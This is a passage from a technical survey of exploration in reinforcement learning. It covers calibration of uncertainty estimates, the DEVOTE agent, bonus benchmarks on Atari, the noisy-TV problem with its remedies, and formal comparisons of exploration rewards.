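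The proof also assumes that every action in every state can lead to every other state in a single step. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a failure probability of 0.05, each of these transitions must have a probability of at least 0.4 percent. The agent then has a 98 percent chance of reaching any particular state within the first 100 episodes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it discovers all the states within $\sqrt T$ episodes with high probability, but the calculation applies to each state separately. With 200 equally likely states, an agent that started with only one on its list would on average still be missing about one after 100 episodes. The assumption also makes deliberate exploration unnecessary, because the agent will reach every state by chance. The assumption fails in a corridor or in Deep Sea, where each step leads only to a neighbouring cell.

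## Do a neural network's uncertainty estimates match its real errors, and does acting on them help?

All the methods above give an agent a number that should be large where its knowledge is poor. For tables, proofs tie that number to the agent's real errors. Neural networks have hardly any such proofs, so researchers have to measure *calibration*, the agreement between the uncertainty an agent reports and the size of its actual errors. They use three kinds of test:

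- They compare the uncertainty with visit counts, as Lobel and colleagues did for their coin-flipping bonus. This is easy in a grid world, but a count measures familiarity, not error.
- They compare the uncertainty with the measured error of the value estimate. To find the true value, they freeze the policy, set a simulator to the state in question, run the policy from there many times and average the returns.
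- They check whether uncertainty is higher in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. The usual score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

An estimate can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an agent reports these uncertainties for four states:

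| State | Uncertainty | Error of the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Familiar | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the correlation between uncertainty and error is only 0.09. Neither score depends on the scale of the uncertainties, so both would stay the same if the agent multiplied all its uncertainties by 10, even though every uncertainty would then be larger than the corresponding error.

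### A check against visit counts

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, give an ordinary Q-network a posterior over all its weights, not only those of the last layer. Their method has three steps:

1. The agent treats each Q-value as the centre of a bell curve over possible returns, so the network assigns a probability to every return.
2. For each weight, the agent keeps a running average $F_i$ of the squared gradient of the log-probability. This average estimates the *Fisher information*, which is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change how well the network fits the returns.
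3. The agent draws each weight from a bell curve around its trained value, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{nF_i}$ after $n$ steps, and runs the network with the drawn weights. The spread of the Q-values over many draws is the epistemic uncertainty.

After 100 steps, a weight with $F_i = 4$ has a standard deviation of 0.05, and one with $F_i = 0.01$ has a standard deviation of 1. A state's value is therefore uncertain when it depends on weights that the data hardly constrain. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem from statistics justifies the bell curve when data are plentiful, but Schmitt and colleagues concede that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions.

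To check the result, they let an agent act at random for 100 episodes on a 30-by-30 Deep Sea grid and compared the spread of its Q-values in each state with the number of visits. The spread tended to fall as visits rose and was much larger in states the agent had never visited.

This is the first kind of test, and the second kind could give quite different results on Deep Sea. Of the 465 reachable cells, only the 30 on the direct route to the treasure have a best possible value other than 0. A network that predicted 0 everywhere would be right about the other 435, including those it had never visited. High uncertainty about those unvisited cells is reasonable given what the agent knows, but it does not correspond to a large error.

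Acting on the estimates helped. On 62 exploration tasks from a standard test suite, the agent matched an ensemble of 20 networks with random priors while using a twentieth of the parameters, and an ordinary DQN barely beat random actions. However, the formula supplies only the pattern of uncertainty, not its scale. Schmitt and colleagues tuned the scale, along with the other exploration settings, by searching powers of ten from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{10}$. Performance also dropped sharply when the network used the common ReLU units, which output 0 for every negative input. They suspect that the resulting zero gradients disturb the estimate of the posterior.

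### Confidence in the gaps between data

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues at ETH Zürich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published a more thorough test. They studied networks that add a fixed random prior to a trained part, found three separate failures, and combined fixes for them in an agent called DEVOTE.

The first failure concerns gaps in the data. As in Osband and colleagues' ensembles, training cancels the prior at the data points, and the uncertainty that remains elsewhere depends on how far this cancellation extends beyond them.

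Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew a random smooth curve and sampled it in three narrow clusters of 50 points. Both an ensemble of ten networks and a network with the usual random prior became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The random prior networks were almost straight lines over this range. If a prior is $0.2x$, a learned correction that cancels it at $x = 2$ and $x = 8$ will probably be $-0.2x$, which also cancels it at $x = 5$.

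Their repair is a prior that wiggles, a sum of $m$ random cosine waves:

$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i)$$

The index $z$ selects one set of random frequencies $\omega_i$ and offsets $b_i$, and so one plausible function. The prior's values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of about $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where the designer chooses the *length scale* $\ell$. With $\ell = 1$, the correlation is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3, so cancelling the prior at $x = 2$ and $x = 8$ gives almost no information about its value at $x = 5$.

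They tested this *random Fourier prior* on eight standard datasets, ten times each, hiding the middle third of the data along one input. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates familiar points from hidden points with unusually large errors.

| Method | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, artificial curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
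| Usual random prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Fourier prior, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Fourier prior, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The Fourier prior is clearly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but on the real datasets the plain ensemble's uncertainty correlates best with the size of the errors, though only weakly. One likely reason is that the ensemble members train on the measured outputs, so they can disagree more where the function is hard to fit. In this test, the uncertainty from the two priors depended only on the inputs, like $\bar q$ in Strehl and Littman's learner. The good result on the artificial curve is weaker evidence because the curve came from the same family of smooth functions as the prior.

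### Prior noise in the reward signal

The second failure appears when the network learns values instead of fitting a fixed curve. If the value estimate is $f + g$, with $f$ trained and $g$ the fixed prior, temporal-difference learning trains $f$ as if the reward were

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z)$$

Suppose the real reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the prior is 0.8 for the current action and −0.5 for the next one. The trained part, $f$, then learns from a reward of −1.25. Along a whole path the extra terms add up to $-g(s,a,z)$, which is the correction $f$ needs, so they would not harm a perfect learner. A real network learns each step only approximately, and its errors pass from one estimate to the next.

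Diaz-Bone and colleagues separate the two jobs. They split the trained part into a *base* network $b$ for the ordinary value, a *corrector* $c$ that cancels the prior, and a third network $u$ that passes leftover uncertainty back from later states. *Temporal uncertainty difference learning* trains each with its own loss:

$$\big(r + \gamma\, b(s',a') - b(s,a)\big)^2$$

$$\big(g(s,a,z) + c(s,a,z)\big)^2$$

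$$\big(\gamma\,(g + c + u)(s',a',z) - u(s,a,z)\big)^2$$

Only the first loss contains the reward, and it does not contain the prior. The second is essentially random network distillation, since $c$ learns to reproduce the negative of a fixed random function. The sum $g + c$ is therefore near 0 where the agent has plenty of data and farther from 0 elsewhere. The third loss propagates this sum back to earlier states, similar to the uncertainty Bellman equation.

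The usual single loss is at most three times the sum of these losses. If the targets are fixed and the networks can fit any function, minimising the separate losses also minimises the single one. Separating the losses matters for real networks, where one part could otherwise compensate for another's errors.

### Measuring the errors on a cartpole

To test calibration directly, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a moving cart and trained only the value networks for two million steps. They then examined 120 states, covering six configurations of cart and pole at 20 rotation speeds each, and used the average return of 16 simulated runs as each state's true value. They classed the third of states closest to the policy's usual experience as familiar and the most remote third as unfamiliar, and excluded the middle third.

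Over three runs and five length scales from 0.5 to 10, the separate losses beat the single loss on both AUROC and correlation with error. The single loss gave similar uncertainty everywhere and slightly overestimated the values. With separate losses, uncertainty was low where the policy had often been and stayed high elsewhere.

In a harder task, a simulated running cheetah, the separate losses improved both scores only for length scales of 2.5 or more. In both tasks the value estimates were still poor in some unfamiliar states, so the separate losses gave better warnings about errors but did not make the errors there smaller. The tests also did not establish whether the uncertainty estimates were the right size, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues caution that their uncertainty bands are not calibrated confidence intervals.

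*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), a method for offline reinforcement learning, rescales an ensemble's disagreement by dividing it by a high percentile of the one-step errors in the agent's value estimates, measured on held-out data. A disagreement of 0.5 becomes 0.25 if that percentile is 2, and 5 if it is 0.1. On one task, removing this step cut the score from 59.3 to 16.1, but each figure comes from a single run. The full method averaged 101.6 over three runs on the same task, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Because the method uses one factor for the whole task, it also can't correct an agent that is overconfident in some states and underconfident in others.

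### Networks that stop adapting

The third failure is in the learner. When the agent explores a region, the uncertainty there falls and the most informative destination moves elsewhere, so the learner's target keeps changing. Neural networks that train for a long time on a changing target can lose the ability to adapt, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. One symptom is a growing share of *dormant* neurons, which hardly respond to any input.

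DEVOTE counters this with *soft resets*, which move each weight part of the way towards a new random value at regular intervals. For example, with a reset strength of 0.5, a weight of 2.0 and a random value of 0.1 give a new weight of 1.05. The resets apply only to the network that passes uncertainty back and to the exploring policy, so the agent keeps what it has learned about reward.

In a U-shaped maze without rewards, the agent explored much more widely with stronger resets. Without resets, it explored the area around its starting point and then stalled, leaving the other arm unvisited. The share of dormant neurons doesn't fully explain the poor exploration, because moderate resets brought that share close to zero and the agent still explored too little.

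### Does the repaired agent explore better?

The finished agent learns two policies. One maximises the base value and is used only to keep the estimate of that value accurate. The other maximises the base value plus the uncertainty and chooses all of the agent's actions.

For this second policy, Diaz-Bone and colleagues changed the third loss to pass back the absolute size of the remainder instead of its signed value, so remainders of 0.4 and −0.4 add up instead of cancelling. The result is no longer a posterior over values, and it overstates uncertainty along long chains for the reason O'Donoghue and colleagues gave, but it guided exploration better. The calibration tests compared the single loss with the signed version, so they did not directly test the quantity DEVOTE acts on.

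The comparison covered five environments, with five runs of each method:

| Environment | Reward | Steps | Result for DEVOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, 50 rows | none | 500,000 | level with the best rival |
| Spiral maze | none | 5 million | widest coverage |
| Simulated cheetah | none | 5 million | widest coverage |
| Four-legged robot with a wall between it and its goal | for moving towards the goal, plus a large one for arriving | 40 million | highest return |
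| Robot arm placing a cube | for lifting the cube, plus a large one for placing it | 40 million | highest return |

In the last two tasks, the agent learns a useful skill from the small rewards and then gets stuck. The robot learns to walk straight towards the wall, and the arm learns to lift the cube, but the rewards don't indicate where to put it.

The first of the four rival methods was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that explores only by varying its actions at random. The other three built on it. The second added random network distillation, the third used Thompson sampling from an ensemble with random priors, and the fourth, SOMBRL, took its uncertainty from a learned model of the world. The rivals' results varied by task. Random network distillation failed in the spiral maze but was the only rival to get the four-legged robot to its goal. With the robot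 arm, it explored less than plain soft actor-critic. Thompson sampling did well in the spiral maze but helped little elsewhere.

Removing one repair at a time showed that the separate losses helped in all three reward-free environments. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the frontier keeps moving. The Fourier prior and the way uncertainty passes back mattered most for the cheetah. The prior made little difference on Deep Sea, because each cell has its own input and almost any random function can tell the cells apart.

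DEVOTE's main weakness is its length scale. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it separately for each environment in a preliminary sweep, picking 1 for three environments and 7.5 for the cheetah and the four-legged robot. The choice strongly affected coverage in the maze and the cheetah task. An agent in a new environment would have to find this setting by trial, and the competing methods used shared settings, so the tuning may explain part of DEVOTE's lead. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also say that they have no theoretical guarantees for calibration or exploration, that they did not test the method on images, and that simple smoothness may be a poor assumption for high-dimensional inputs.

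### Better bonuses, much the same scores

An agent that explores poorly may have a bad uncertainty estimate, or it may have a good one and fail to benefit from it. We can't tell which from its score, so the most useful experiments vary either the estimate or how the agent uses it, while holding the other fixed.

Earlier studies had paired each new bonus with its own learner and amount of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues instead gave every method the same learner, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and 200 million frames of play. They ran each method five times and tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was customary. They first published the comparison in a workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). The fuller version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), extended it to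 60 Atari games.

The candidates included two kinds of pseudo-count, random network distillation, and a curiosity bonus based on errors in predicting the next state. Two agents explored without a bonus, one using epsilon-greedy and the other using *noisy networks*, which add learned amounts of random noise to the weights. The table shows how much the effect varied, with scores for four of the six methods on five of the games after 50 million frames.

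| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Noisy networks | Pseudo-counts of 2016 | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,493 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 904 | 636 | 991 |
| *Venture* | 1,460 | 1,220 | 1,118 | 1,435 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 4,433 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 64 | 5 | 62 |

By 200 million frames, random network distillation and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, far above epsilon-greedy, and the newer bonuses were no better than the pseudo-counts of 2016. On the six other games classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy, and they did clearly worse on *Gravitar*. Over all 60 games, only noisy networks improved on epsilon-greedy by a significant margin. The bonuses raised scores on a few games but lowered them by roughly as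 much on others.

Ali Taïga and colleagues then tuned two of the bonuses on five different games and got the same result. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except when using random network distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

These results suggest that a stronger learner makes a bonus redundant. Rainbow replays surprising transitions more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without an incentive to go back for it. The games were called "hard" because a plain DQN failed at them, but that label was out of date by 2019. The experiments tested whether acting on a bonus helps, but didn't measure whether any bonus was accurate. They also used games where a good learner with random exploration already does fairly well, whereas random exploration has practically no chance in Deep Sea or the diabolical lock.

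### Learning from other members' data

Ensembles have a drawback unrelated to the quality of their uncertainty estimates. The ten members of a bootstrapped DQN take turns playing and share their data, so each learns mostly from the behaviour of the other nine. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting loss in performance in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*.

One study trained ensembles of ten agents with separate networks on 55 Atari games, with five runs per game, and on four simulated movement tasks, with 30 runs each. A single agent with the same network size and amount of data did better than the individual members in most of the games and in three of the four movement tasks. Letting the members vote on each action, or averaging their actions in the movement tasks, often closed the gap. Earlier studies had often reported only these combined results.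 In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members were significantly worse than the single agent, so the gain in those games came mainly from voting rather than exploration.

To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of ordinary agents without any ensemble. One agent played 90 percent of the episodes and the other 10 percent, and both trained on the same batches of data. The agent that played less ended up far behind, by about as much as an ensemble member falls behind a single agent. The data covered the same states for both, and neither agent used an uncertainty estimate, so poor coverage and poor calibration can't explain the gap. The agents differed in how much of the data came from their own play. If an agent overrates an action that the other agent never takes, the shared data will not correct the mistake.

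The exploration itself probably helped. Ensemble members outperformed the passive agents even though they learned from nine different policies, which should be harder than learning from one. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the wider coverage was valuable and that the difficulty of learning from others' data hid much of the benefit.

A side task in which each member also learns to predict the other members' value functions worked better than the more obvious remedies. It adds at most 5 percent more parameters, and in a simulated humanoid task it cut the members' shortfall from about 3,000 points to about 500. It also gave the best combined policy in both Atari and the movement tasks. Among the other remedies, a larger memory of past experience helped in two of the movement tasks but not consistently in Atari. Using fewer members, or letting them share layers, improved the individual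 members but made voting less useful. Training each member on its own data at least half the time did not close the gap.

### One bonus, several learners and rewards

Malegaonkar and colleagues (August 2026) kept the bonus formulas fixed and varied the learner and the reward. They trained agents with five kinds of memory network and one network without memory, on three tasks where the agent sees only part of its situation. Each agent trained with no bonus, with the elliptical bonus E3B, or with NovelD, which rewards a rise in novelty the first time the agent sees something in an episode. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes without a bonus and with E3B, averaged over ten runs, for four of the six networks.

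| Network | Invisible path | Distant cue | Repeating a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 → 18 | 50 → 92 | 90 → 90 |
| RetNet | 16 → 56 | 49 → 91 | 0 → 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 → 63 | 76 → 97 | 33 → 31 |
| No memory | 6 → 0 | 35 → 50 | 0 → 0 |

In the first task, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and every wrong step sends it back to the start. The bonus makes the agent try more steps, but this helps only networks that can remember the path. In the second, the agent must look at an object near the start and recall it at a distant junction. Guessing succeeds half the time and remembering one object is easy, so the bonus brings most of the weak networks close to the top score. In the third, the agent is given ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse. This task requires no exploration, and the bonus has no notable effect.

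The reward mattered as much as the network. On the invisible path, a small penalty for each wrong step cut RetNet's success rate from 16 percent to 0, although the best possible policy did not change. The agent had learned to stay on squares it knew to be safe. Adding the E3B exploration bonus raised its success rate to 55 percent. NovelD did equally well, although its bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty, compared with 2.6 times for E3B, so the bonus did not have to outweigh the penalty to help.

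A bonus can still help when rewards are frequent. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded the agent for returning to squares it already knew, RetNet succeeded in 7 percent of episodes without a bonus and 55 percent with the E3B bonus. When they rewarded it for each new step along the path, which directly trains the memory the task needs, it succeeded in 75 percent without a bonus but only 61 percent with E3B.

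Their explanation uses a small state machine that reproduces the expected reward. On the invisible path, one state is enough because the machine only has to give a reward at the goal, so the reward never trains the agent to remember the route. For the dictated sequence, any such machine must store all the symbols. A theorem explains the lack of effect in the dictation task, but the evidence for the difference between the other two tasks comes from experiments with one learning algorithm and small worlds with a few discrete actions.

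## When does an accurate measure of novelty send the agent the wrong way?

An exploration bonus can mislead an agent even if the bonus accurately measures what its designers intended, such as surprise or rarity. It may still be high in places where the agent has nothing to learn.

### The noisy television

An agent that earns a bonus for every observation it fails to predict will stay in front of a television showing random static, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Laurent Orseau described an early form of it in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. His first knowledge-seeking agent worked only in worlds without randomness. In a world with randomness, it might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

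*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) divides the problem into state noise, where the television is already on, and action-triggered noise, where the agent holds the remote control and can bring up a new picture at any time. The test worlds in *CIG* (2026) use action-triggered noise, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that even an agent with a perfect model of the world would seek out the most random transitions it can find, because its expected bonus for a random transition equals that transition's entropy. The study tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest room. The agent never found the reward without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach the reward every time. Adding a television and an action that changed the channel drastically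 slowed the curious agent's learning, although some agents still learned the route after enough training.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists four causes of high prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation avoids the second and third by using a fixed target. But if the observations themselves are random, the predictor keeps receiving unfamiliar inputs.

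*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a grid world with one noisy room. An agent with random network distillation spent two to four times as much of each episode there as an agent that trained only on reaching a goal, even after finding the goal. It also visited 91 percent of the 371 states, compared with 36 percent for the other agent. The noise had inflated the number of states, so the higher coverage was a sign of distraction.

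### Two lamps

A small example separates what prediction error and visit counts respond to. Suppose an agent can look at two lamps. The first is always on, but the agent doesn't know this at the start. The second is on or off at random with equal probability. If a lamp was on in $k$ of $n$ looks, the agent predicts "on" with probability $\hat p = (k+1)/(n+2)$. Its bonus is the squared difference between this prediction and the outcome, scored as 1 or 0. For a lamp that is on with true probability $p$, the average bonus is

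$$p(1-p) + (\hat p - p)^2$$

The first term is the aleatoric part. The second is the part that more looks can remove.

| Looks at each lamp | Average bonus, steady lamp | Average bonus, random lamp | Removable part for the random lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 98 | 0.0001 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 |

Before the agent looks at either lamp, their bonuses are equal, although looking can remove all of the error for the steady lamp and none for the random one. After eight looks at each, the random lamp's bonus is 27 times the steady lamp's, and the agent will watch the random lamp from then on.

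A count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ doesn't trap the agent, because the bonus falls to 0.1 after a hundred looks at each lamp, and any real reward can soon outweigh it. But the bonus is the same for both lamps, so the agent divides its looks equally, and half of them go to a lamp from which it can learn almost nothing more. With one steady lamp and nine random ones, 90 percent of its looks would go to the random ones.

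Even this depends on counting lamps rather than pictures. A screen of random pixels almost never shows the same picture twice, so a bonus based on counting pictures would never fade.

### Rewarding only the error that can still fall

One remedy is to reward the agent for improvement in its model instead of for error, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. The simplest version measures how much the error on an observation falls after one training step on that observation, but this rewards noise too. Suppose the prediction for the random lamp is 0.5, the lamp turns out to be on, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way to 1. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which looks like progress of 0.05. The next look produces a similar gain, and the gains never end if the training steps stay the same size.

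Hou and colleagues avoid this by training a second network to predict how large the previous model's error usually was for a given observation and action. The bonus is this prediction minus the current model's error on the new observation, both on a logarithmic scale. For pure noise, the two are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero.

They tested the method on a version of MountainCar with an extra action that freezes the car and returns random numbers as the observation. Adding this action reduced their agent's coverage of the state space from 76.5 to 67.0 percent, compared with a drop from 91.2 to 61.0 percent for an agent that uses ensemble disagreement and from 45.5 to 28.0 percent for random network distillation. The new method lost the least coverage to noise, but it explored less than the ensemble without noise. With noise, its lead over the ensemble is smaller than the variation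 between its five runs.

In April 2026, Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, proposed a different repair. Ideally, they argue, the agent's reward after each training step would be the total fall in the model's error over every transition it has ever visited. Recomputing all those errors at every step would be far too expensive, but without discounting most of them cancel. Suppose the error on one transition is 5 when the agent visits it and later falls to 3, 2 and finally 1. The improvements of 2, 1 and 1 add up to 4, which is just the first error minus the last. The reward for a transition is therefore

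$$\text{reward} = e_{\text{visit}} - e_{\text{end}}$$

where $e_{\text{visit}}$ is the model's error on the transition at the time of the visit and $e_{\text{end}}$ is the error that the fully trained model would make on it.

The final error is unknown, so a small network called the *critic* learns to predict it. The critic trains on the error that remains just after the model updates on each transition. It only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, which is easier than learning what comes next. Setting the final error to zero in the formula gives the plain prediction-error bonus, and replacing it with the error after one update gives the one-step version of Schmidhuber's measure.

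The test world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each with a picture of 200 black-and-white pixels. Each cell in the left half keeps the same picture, while each cell in the right half shows new random pixels on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the error in a random cell cannot fall below $0.5\sqrt{200} \approx 7.07$. If the model's current error is 7.2 in a random cell and 5 in a learnable one, a prediction-error bonus is larger for the random cell. The exact reward would be 0.13 for the random cell and 5 for the learnable one.

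The agents started next to the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error in the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that each agent spent in that half.

| What the agent's reward uses | Final error | Share of steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| Random network distillation on pictures | 6.84 | 1% |
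| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 | 32% |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation on positions | 2.22 | 53% |
| Critic, one entry per cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| True final error, supplied by the experimenters | 1.74 | 95% |

In the learnable half, the prediction-error agent's model ended up no better than an untrained one. Random network distillation failed when it received the pictures as input and did fairly well when it received the agent's position. Counting pictures and counting lamps differed in the same way. The neural critic was also the fastest. Its model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation on positions and 25,300 for the critic without a neural network.

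Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to the time it spent on random cells. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent spent a larger share of its time in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent did, yet finished with more than twice the error. The order of visits may also matter, since the model trains only on the current cell and can overwrite what it learned about other cells.

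If the critic underestimates the final error of a random cell, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data to correct the estimate. Overestimating the final error of a learnable cell is harder to correct, because the reward is zero and the agent returns only through the random moves that make up 30 percent of its choices. The evidence comes from one small grid without obstacles, where random movement easily reaches the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on larger problems.

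### Noisy rewards and drifting rewards

Randomness also affects how much an agent can learn about rewards. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies choices between several options. Each option's true value drifts at random over time (*volatility*), and the agent sees it only through noisy rewards (*stochasticity*). Both make the agent more uncertain, so optimism and Thompson sampling explore more in either case.

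To measure what exploring is worth, Piray uses a classic thought experiment. At every step, the agent either tries a single option or retires on a fixed salary forever. The salary at which it is indifferent, minus the option's current estimate, is the *exploration bonus* that the option deserves. For options whose drift and noise both follow bell curves, Piray proves three results, each with the other quantities held fixed:

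- The bonus never rises as the observation noise grows.
- The bonus never falls as the drift grows.
- The bonus never falls as the posterior variance grows.

The first result holds because an agent with clean observations could add random noise to them itself and copy any strategy available to an agent with noisy observations, so it can't do worse than that agent. The other two results hold because the agent can keep an option that turns out well and drop one that turns out badly, so a wider range of possible values is worth more to it.

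For example, two options without drift might each have a posterior variance of 4 but noise variances of 1 and 100. An optimistic agent that ranks options by estimate plus spread gives both the same bonus. One try reduces the first option's posterior variance to 0.8 but the second's only to 3.85, so trying the second reveals much less. Drift can make a familiar option worth testing again. If the first option's true value drifts with a variance of 0.5 per step, its posterior variance climbs from 0.8 to 5.8 after ten steps without a try, although its visit count stays the same.

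The first result is easy to overstate because it compares options with equal posterior variance. Over a long run, a noisier option also keeps a larger posterior variance, which raises its bonus by the third result.

Piray also derived a formula for the bonus, called CAUSE, that falls as noise increases and generally rises as drift increases. The table shows the total discounted shortfall in reward over 200 steps with four options, averaged over 1,000 runs.

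| Rule | Options differ in noise | Options differ in drift |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| Optimism based on the posterior spread | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| CAUSE | 74.0 | 103.3 |

Both standard methods did worse than never exploring when the options differed mainly in noise, but exploring cut the shortfall by more than half when the options differed mainly in drift.

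The theorems assume that the agent knows how much noise and drift each option has. An agent that has to infer them can confuse the two. In a simulation, an agent that could not adjust its noise estimate mistook noise for drift and explored the noisier options 2.6 times as often as an agent that estimated both. The analysis also covers only choices between separate options, where no action changes the agent's situation.

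### An alarm that may never ring

In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues at Stanford University used one simple machine to determine whether an agent that perfectly maximised a given exploration reward would gather the best evidence available.

The machine has an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. Each possible delay is one possible world, and "never" is another. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes:

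- *Inspect* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then goes blank.
- *Play* keeps the display on. The display shows a digit that depends on which of two buttons the agent presses and a colour that is a fair coin flip. It works the same way in every world, and the agent knows the rule.

From then on, display observations alternate with alarm observations, which show whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. The agent gets alarm observations in both modes.

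Inspecting is clearly the better way to learn about the machine. To make this precise, Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by what their *histories*, the records of actions and observations, could reproduce. A *decoder* is a rule, possibly a random one, that turns one policy's history into an imitation of another's without knowing which world is the real one. The error of imitating a target $T$ from a history $E$ is

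$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G\, \sup_{w}\; d_{\text{TV}}\big(G E_w,\, T_w\big)$$

Here $G$ is the decoder, $w$ is the world, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitation and the real history give to any event. The formula gives the best decoder's error in its worst world. In any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, using the imitation in place of the real history lowers the expected payoff by at most this error. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, its histories can reproduce every finite history of the other to any accuracy. It explores *strictly* better if the reverse fails.

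A decoder can reproduce a playing agent's history perfectly from an inspecting agent's history by copying the alarm reports and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. It cannot use a playing agent's history to reproduce the answer that inspection gives, because after any number of silent reports the history is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never ring. If the decoder answers "it will ring" with probability $q$, its error is $q$ in the world where the alarm never rings and $1-q$ in the world where it rings later, so the larger error is at least 0.5. A policy that inspects with probability $s$ has an error of $(1-s)/2$, however long it runs.

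### Why counts, surprise and empowerment favour playing

Three well-known exploration rewards all lead an agent that maximises them to play.

*Counts.* The first reward is a bonus of one over the square root of a pseudo-count, based on how often each of the four possible observations has occurred. After inspecting, the agent sees the "nothing" observation every time, with at most two exceptions, so its bonus shrinks quickly. The display spreads the observations over more labels, which keeps the counts lower. Over 10,000 steps, inspecting earns at most 202 in total, while always pressing the second button earns at least 278. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus plays. If the horizon is infinite, every policy earns an infinite total, so the objective cannot distinguish between them.

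*Surprise.* The second reward is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. Suppose the agent initially thinks the alarm is equally likely to ring or never ring. Inspection reveals which is true and shows a random colour, so the average surprise is 2 bits. The first observation after choosing to play is uniform noise, which also averages 2 bits, so the first step's reward is the same for an answer as for noise. After that, the display's random colour gives another bit at every second step, while the blank display gives nothing. Playing is therefore the best policy for every discount factor below 1, although the agent understands the display perfectly and has nothing to learn from it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that agents that seek entropy have the same weakness, because noise distracts them from finding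 out which world they are in.

*Empowerment* measures how strongly the agent's actions can influence a later observation. While the display is on, the choice of button determines the digit, which gives a reward of one bit every second step, or half a bit per step on average. With the display off, the buttons do nothing, so inspection eliminates the reward. The reward measures influence correctly, but the agent already knows everything it could learn by pressing the buttons.

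Rewarding an even spread of visits over states can also fail. In a separate example with three states, the best policy for this objective makes a random move instead of running a test that would reveal how the world works, because the random move spreads visits more evenly.

These results describe the policies that maximise each objective exactly. Viteri and colleagues trained no agents, and a trained agent may never reach the maximum. It may also gather evidence during training that its final policy would not gather, for instance by inspecting in early episodes.

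### When information gain rewards every improvement

*Information gain* is the change in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. If $p$ and $p'$ are its probabilities for each world before and after an observation, the gain is

$$\sum_w p'(w)\log_2\frac{p'(w)}{p(w)}$$

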